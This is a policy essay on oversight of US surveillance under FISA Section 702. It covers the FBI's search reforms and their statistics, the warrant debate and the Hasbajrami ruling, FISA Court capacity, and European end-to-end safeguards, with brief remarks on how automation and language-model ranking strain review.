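The Supreme Court has made it harder to strengthen American advisory bodies by giving them the power to issue orders. If Congress let the Board suspend an FBI agent's access to Section 702 data, the Board would almost certainly be exercising executive power, and under *Slaughter* the President could dismiss its members whatever the statute said. An overseer inside the executive branch can therefore have binding powers or some hope of legal protection from dismissal, but probably not both. Congress could give the power to judges instead. It could also create its own inspectorate, which the President couldn't dismiss, but that body could only investigate and report.

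The administration's constitutional argument deserves some weight. Voters can punish a president for what his officials do, but they can't vote out a board, and an independent overseer can be lazy, partisan or wrong. This argument is persuasive for an agency like the Federal Trade Commission, which makes rules and takes companies to court. It is weaker for a body whose main job is to tell Congress what the President's officials are doing with secret powers, because voters can't punish conduct they never hear about.

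### Why the known failures happened

The failures described so far have five main causes. Several failures fit more than one row of the table, so sorting them is partly a matter of judgement.

| Cause | Example | Does automation make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Reviewers could read only a fraction of the FBI's searches in 2020 and 2021 | Yes, if software multiplies the searches |
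| No access | The FISA Court didn't know what the NSA's bundles contained, and the British Commissioner didn't know how MI5 stored data | Yes, a lot |
| No expertise | FBI staff opened items for years after a coding error had stopped their deletion | Yes, a lot |
| No power | The British government rejected its committee's advice within hours | Not directly |
| No will | The government has kept the March ruling secret past its legal deadline | Not directly |

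The worst delays came from overseers' lack of access and expertise, and doubling the number of reviewers reading the same paperwork wouldn't have shortened them. Automation makes both problems worse because it moves decisions from written requests into software. Better tools and more technical staff would help with both, but only if the agency is required to give overseers access.

The capacity explanation fits the FBI's searches about Americans quite well, because ordinary violations became rare once the number of searches fell and reviewers read them all. But the overseers who lost their jobs in 2025 mattered for a different kind of failure, in which the people in charge order the misuse of data. Software could flag a search on a candidate's staff, but if the candidate's opponent can fire the person who receives the alert, that person may not pursue it.

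Automation makes it more harmful for overseers to lose their power or for a government to lose its will to obey the law, though it doesn't cause either loss. A leader who has silenced his overseers can do more with software than with analysts.

A shortage of staff can also be a choice, so it is sometimes evidence that leaders lack the will to support oversight. The FBI has more than 35,000 employees, and a director who wanted to fill the vacancies in its audit office could surely have done so. A government can weaken an overseer by freezing its budget as well as by firing its members, and budget freezes lead to far fewer lawsuits. An overseer with too few technical staff also has to rely on the agency to explain its own systems, which makes it less independent in practice than in law.

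Lack of access and expertise is the main limit on overseeing honest mistakes, and more funding can do a lot to reduce it. Independence matters most when a government deliberately abuses surveillance, because any tool an overseer buys helps only if someone is free to act on the findings.

### Signs of nominal oversight

Oversight can become nominal without anyone repealing a law. Outsiders can't see the secret work, but they can watch for some signs of it.

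| Sign | What would count | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty seats | No quorum for a year or more | Present at the Board since January 2025 |
| Unpublished findings | A ruling or report still secret after its legal deadline | Present |
| Violations without consequence | The same fault returns, and nobody loses access, a post or a power | Mixed: a similar filter reportedly followed the first, but the FBI suspends access after improper searches |
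| No refusals | Years of approvals without a rejection or a correction | Absent: the FISA Court rejected an application in February 2025 and objected to the filters in 2026 |
| No criticism | Reports that only praise the agency | Mostly absent |

Two of these signs are clearly present, but the FISA Court is more than nominal. The court relies on the government's own reports, so the most worrying change would be a fall in the number of problems the Justice Department reports to it while the software is changing quickly. That could mean the agencies had become more careful, or that people had stopped looking for problems. A random inspection by an outsider would help to tell which.

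Any one sign can also have an ordinary explanation. The Board was down to a single member in March 2017 too, after another member's term ended, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). It had a quorum again by the end of 2018, after the Senate confirmed new members. This time the President removed three members himself, and his lawyers are still defending his right to do so in court.

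## Would limits on collection and searching work better than more review?

An agency can't misuse a message it never collected, even if its oversight is weak. Some critics of surveillance therefore want governments to limit collection and searches to what overseers can check, rather than hire more reviewers to check whatever agencies collect.

When there are more searches than staff can review, after-the-fact review lets the searches continue while unread records pile up, and the agency faces no consequences for the backlog. If a limit requires agents to get approval first, the searches wait, so the agency has a reason to search less or ask for more judges.

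### Four kinds of limit

A legislature can narrow what agencies collect, or require a warrant before anyone reads an American's messages. It can also require preventive controls, which are software rules that block improper searches or make them harder. Finally, it can ban or cap certain kinds of automated analysis while leaving the data in place.

Section 702 offers one clear example of a limit on collection that worked after five years of special search rules had failed. Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages that mentioned a target's address but weren't to or from the target. This "abouts" collection was one reason that the NSA's bundles contained emails between people inside the United States. The FISA Court imposed the search rules in 2011, but analysts broke them, and in 2017 the NSA ended the practice, although it said it would lose some useful data. Congress banned "abouts" collection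 in 2024, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that it hasn't resumed.

But in 2024 Congress also widened the definition of the companies that must hand over data. It now includes most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, with exceptions such as hotels and restaurants. The government told the Board that it has used the new definition only in the limited way it promised Congress. That promise is a weaker safeguard than a narrow definition, because somebody has to keep checking that the government honors it.

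Narrower collection would reduce the store of Americans' messages. It wouldn't correct many targeting errors, because there aren't many. The Board reports that the NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82 per cent of the time from 2021 to 2024. But an agency can't always know in advance which foreigner will matter, and it may not be able to recover the messages it didn't collect.

Limits on automated analysis are the least tested of the four. The best precedent is a February 2023 ruling on policing by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a Hamburg law on automated police data analysis and restricted a similar one in Hesse. The court treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection, because software can produce new knowledge about people by combining files. It said legislators could limit the intrusion by restricting the types and amount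 of data and the methods of analysis.

Under Section 702, a ban might stop a model from ranking Americans whom no analyst had named. A cap might let it show an analyst at most five such people per question, so the search for the Dubai trader's American helpers would return five names instead of 20. A cap also limits the reviewers' workload. If a team can check 100 profiles a week, Congress or the court can set the cap at 100 a week.

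Analysts could get around a cap per question by asking more questions, so the limit would have to cover a whole investigation or agency. A cap might also exclude the person analysts needed to find. An overseer couldn't enforce either rule without seeing what the software does, so these limits still require inspectors with technical access.

### What the FBI changed

The FBI's search reforms are the best test of preventive controls, because the Bureau changed its software and rules several times and published yearly counts.

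The simplest change was to a default setting. Before the summer of 2021, agents with the right access who searched the FBI's systems also searched Section 702 data unless they switched that source off. Many had probably been searching the data without meaning to. The FBI reversed the default, so agents now have to choose to include it.

The second change, that same summer, required agents to get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more search terms. One wrong assumption in a batch can produce thousands of improper searches, so one lawyer's review can prevent many violations. The 2024 law extended the rule to batches of any size.

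The requirement to write down reasons came earlier, in 2019, and didn't end the widespread violations. An agent who misunderstands the standard can write down a bad reason in good faith. The requirement probably helped reviewers more than it restrained agents, at least until the FBI improved its training and made lawyers read the reasons first.

The legal restrictions came last. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American and banned nearly all searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. It also barred political appointees from approving batch searches and certain sensitive ones. The FBI went further and let only lawyers approve searches about Americans. It later considered letting other supervisors approve some, but decided against it for the time being, according to DOJ OIG.

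The table compares these changes with the number of search terms about U.S. persons in each December-to-November reporting year.

| Year | Main changes | Search terms compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | New default; lawyers approve large batches | Up about 250% |
| 2022 | Special approval for sensitive searches; more training | Down 96% |
| 2023 | Escalating penalties for repeated careless searches | Down 52% |
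| 2024 | Approval for every search about an American; ban on most crime-only searches | Down 90% |
| 2025 | No comparable change | Up 34% |

### Did the reforms cause the fall?

The first drop fits the reforms well. One investigation produced about 1.9 million searches in 2021 and accounts for most of that year's rise, but even excluding those searches, the total fell by about 89 per cent the following year. The new default is the most likely main cause because it applied to every search by every agent. But training and batch approval arrived at nearly the same time, and yearly totals aren't enough to separate the effects of the three changes.

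The second big drop is harder to credit to the 2024 law. President Biden signed it on 20 April, almost five months into the FBI's reporting year. At the 2023 pace, agents would have used about 22,000 search terms by then, but the FBI counted only 5,518 for the entire year. Even if agents had used all of them before the law took effect, their pace must already have fallen by about three quarters.

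The penalties the FBI introduced in 2023 may explain some of this earlier fall, or agents may have become careful while Congress was debating the law. A large investigation may also have ended. Investigations of cyberattacks by foreign states produced a large share of the searches in 2023, and a single investigation can involve thousands of possible victims. The law may still have kept the number of searches low afterwards.

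Some of the fall may be in useful searches. ODNI attributes the low numbers partly to "individual caution", and several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that agents might be failing to run searches they should run. The inspector general reported their views but didn't analyse the causes. Auditors could check this by giving agents the facts of old cases and asking which searches they would run now.

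Agents might also have moved their searches to other agencies. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved about 4,100 more content search terms in 2024 than in 2023, while the FBI's count fell by about 51,600. Even if every extra term replaced an FBI search, that would explain only about 8 per cent of the fall.

Uncounted searches raise a more serious doubt, because the FBI's filtering tool let agents select an American without creating an ordinary query. The government hasn't published how often they did so. The published drop in searches therefore shows that agents used the search box much less, and probably that they searched for fewer Americans, but it doesn't prove that they read fewer Americans' messages.

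The evidence for better compliance is stronger, because reviewers read the searches themselves. The inspector general found several reforms particularly effective, including some that came before the 2024 law. But the inspector general had only a year of data since the law and wouldn't say that the FBI's problems were over. Many witnesses also complained that technical limits in the FBI's main search system still made improper searches harder to prevent.

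Preventive controls work best against accidents. A default setting prevents unintended searches of the data, but someone who wants to read a former partner's mail will change the setting. Requiring a lawyer's approval makes that harder, though he can tell the lawyer the same lie he would write in the log.

### The warrant debate

Reformers want a judge, instead of a colleague, to approve deliberate searches. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House in April 2024 on a tie, 212 to 212. Three bills in the current Congress would require one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

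The most ambitious proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Lee and their House allies first introduced in 2023. That version would have required a warrant to search for Americans' messages, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some searches for malicious software. It would also have restricted purchases from data brokers and searches of data collected under Executive Order 12333. Without these restrictions, an agent who couldn't get a warrant might look for the same person in another database.

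In April 2026 the House passed a renewal that contained no warrant rule but set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse. Forty-two Democrats supported it and 22 Republicans opposed it, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that in November the Attorney General and the heads of ODNI and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law.

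One of the two arguments officials make against a warrant is about speed. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators at his confirmation hearing that getting a warrant "in real time" wasn't compatible with protecting Americans. Reformers answer that urgent cases can go through an individual FISA order, as Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues. FISA already lets the Attorney General approve emergency surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. A similar exception for searches would answer most of this objection.

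The other argument is better. ODNI says that agents often search for an American as a first step, before they have probable cause. In the Ohio case, the customs record shows that the sales manager's firm shipped parts to the trader. That justifies some curiosity about the manager, but it hardly proves that he is a foreign agent. An emergency exception wouldn't help, because the agent running the search would still need probable cause within days.

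The loss might be smaller than it sounds. If the agent already knows about the trader, she can search for him without a warrant and read his mail, including the manager's messages. A warrant rule would hinder her more when she has only an American's name and no idea which foreigners he knows, which is also the kind of search the rule is meant to restrict. The Board's staff say that searches about Americans have helped avert threats to life and infrastructure, but the public can't judge from those examples how many of the searches would have failed under a warrant rule with exceptions.

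Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that the government shouldn't need a new warrant just because it has a new reason to look at information it has already collected, according to KIOS. That is a fair description of Section 702 from the agencies' side. But nobody showed a judge any reason to read the sales manager's messages when the NSA collected them, so a warrant for him would be the first.

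### The Hasbajrami ruling

In December 2024 a federal court in Brooklyn became the first to hold that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches. The FBI had arrested the defendant, a lawful permanent resident named Agron Hasbajrami, in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government disclosed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 surveillance.

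In 2019, the appeals court had sent the case back to decide whether the FBI's searches for Hasbajrami's messages were lawful. Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that they weren't. She accepted that the government can sometimes search without a warrant for foreign intelligence, but only if getting a warrant would have hindered its work. The FBI had searched over many months, and the government hadn't explain­ed why it couldn't have sought a warrant. Hasbajrami still lost because the judge let the evidence stand, finding that the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith.

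Croner (2025), in *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*, argues that the judge wrongly treated intelligence work like an ordinary criminal investigation. He points out that the FBI used its search results to show probable cause for an individual FISA order against Hasbajrami. This supports the government's point about first steps, because a warrant rule might have stopped the FBI from getting that evidence. But it doesn't show that the FBI lacked other grounds for a warrant when it searched.

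Some supporters of warrants also worry about the decision. Just Security's *The Dangerous Foreign Intelligence Exception Loophole in the Hasbajrami Decision* warns that the exception could apply so often that the warrant rule would mean little, since getting a warrant always takes some effort and the government can cite that effort in the next case. Congress could prevent this by writing a narrower exception into law.

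The case is back before the appeals court, which had not ruled by late March 2026. A decision upholding the warrant rule would apply only to federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The FISA Court, which disagrees with the rule, could keep approving warrantless searches, while judges in those states could exclude the results from trials. The decision might make no difference to an analyst whose searches never lead to a trial.

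### How many warrants would that be?

Croner also argues that the FISA Court couldn't handle the workload. He counts 69,207 searches about Americans in 2023, compared with 352 individual orders from 11 judges who work there part-time. His total adds the published figures for all four agencies, although the agencies count different things. The same sum for 2025 is 23,465, about a third as many.

A warrant rule for message contents would leave out the NSA's metadata searches, so the 2025 starting point is 15,137 search terms. The number of applications is then:

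search terms × share that needs a warrant ÷ terms per application

The share of searches that need a warrant depends on when the rule applies. If agents need a warrant only to read what a search finds, they won't need one for searches that find nothing. FBI staff opened results from 245 of the 1,081 searches they ran for court cases in 2025, or about 23 per cent. The table uses that rate for all four agencies, though other kinds of search may have quite different rates. Two further assumptions are that each application takes a judge two hours and that a full-time judge works 1,600 hours a year.

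| Rule | Applications a year | Multiple of the 278 individual orders in 2025 | Full-time judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for every content search term | 15,137 | 54 | 19 |
| The same, FBI only | 7,413 | 27 | 9 |
| Warrant only to read results, all four agencies | About 3,400 | 12 | 4 |
| The same, with three terms per application | About 1,100 | 4 | 1 or 2 |

The last row is plausible because one person often accounts for several search terms, and a judge could consider them together. Exceptions for consent and emergencies, along with agents' reluctance to apply, would reduce the total further. Repeat searches would increase it, because ODNI counts a term once even if an agent needs a second warrant months later. Government lawyers would also have to draft the applications, and they might run out of time before the judges did.

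Croner is right that the present court couldn't handle a warrant for every search term. But requiring a warrant only to read the results would take just a few more judges, and ordinary federal courts already consider tens of thousands of search warrants a year. This rule would have been impossible at the FBI's 2021 search volume. Simple software changes have since reduced the number of searches enough to make it realistic.

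Automation could make it unworkable to require a warrant for each search. If an AI agent runs 200 searches per task, the warrant requests would soon overwhelm any court. Requiring a warrant for each American whose messages an analyst wants to read would be more practical.

### Would judges approve almost everything?

From 1979 to 2012 the government made nearly 34,000 applications for FISA surveillance and searches, and the FISA Court rejected about a dozen. Critics call the court a rubber stamp, but the rejection count doesn't include the changes that judges demand before they approve an application. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told senators that over three months in 2013, about 24 per cent of applications changed substantially because of the court's questions. Government lawyers are also supposed to drop weak applications before a judge sees them.

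The court still rejects some applications. In January 2025 it rejected one because the government hadn't shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. It also rejected one of that year's three Section 702 applications. Three decisions are too few for a meaningful refusal rate, but they suggest that judges closely examine rules that will govern thousands of searches.

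Reviewers may examine an application less closely after seeing a thousand like it. The FISA Court issued about 25 individual orders per judge in 2025. Requiring a warrant for every content search term would mean almost 1,400 applications per judge. The three-member Dutch board that approves surveillance already decides about 18 requests per working day. Neither high volume nor a low refusal rate proves that approval has become routine. A better test would be to have a second judge decide a random sample of applications without knowing the first judge's decision.

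Even a careful judge depends on what the government writes in its application. In 2016 and 2017, the FISA Court approved four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. A judge had read every application, but the mistakes were discovered only because investigators later compared the applications with the FBI's files.

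### Safeguards at every stage

The European Court of Human Rights requires countries to combine limits with review. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception that Edward Snowden had exposed, the court ruled that a state may intercept messages in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards", because the intrusion grows as the agency moves from collecting messages in bulk to examining an individual's messages.

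The court divided the process into four stages. The agency intercepts and stores messages, its computers apply search terms to them, analysts examine what the computers select, and the agency keeps, uses or shares the results. At each stage, the agency must consider whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, and independent overseers must be able to supervise it and review it afterwards.

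Britain's old system failed in three ways. A minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. The applications didn't describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use. And nobody had to approve search terms linked to a particular person before analysts used them. A 2016 law added a requirement that a judge also approve the warrants.

The European rule is less strict than a warrant for each search, because it lets officials within the agency approve the personal search terms. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the majority had accepted far too much. The ruling doesn't bind the United States, and American officials say Section 702 isn't bulk collection because analysts choose each target. But the ruling does address a weakness in the American warrant debate, which focuses on searches for Americans, with little attention to who enters the database or what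 happens to the results.

The four stages are hard to apply to language models, because a model can interpret the contents of every message while selecting what to show an analyst. If safeguards become strict only when a person starts reading, they apply after the software has assessed everyone in the database. An agency would have a stronger case that it meets the European standard if it got approval for the ranking, including its purpose, the data it may use and how many people it may single out.
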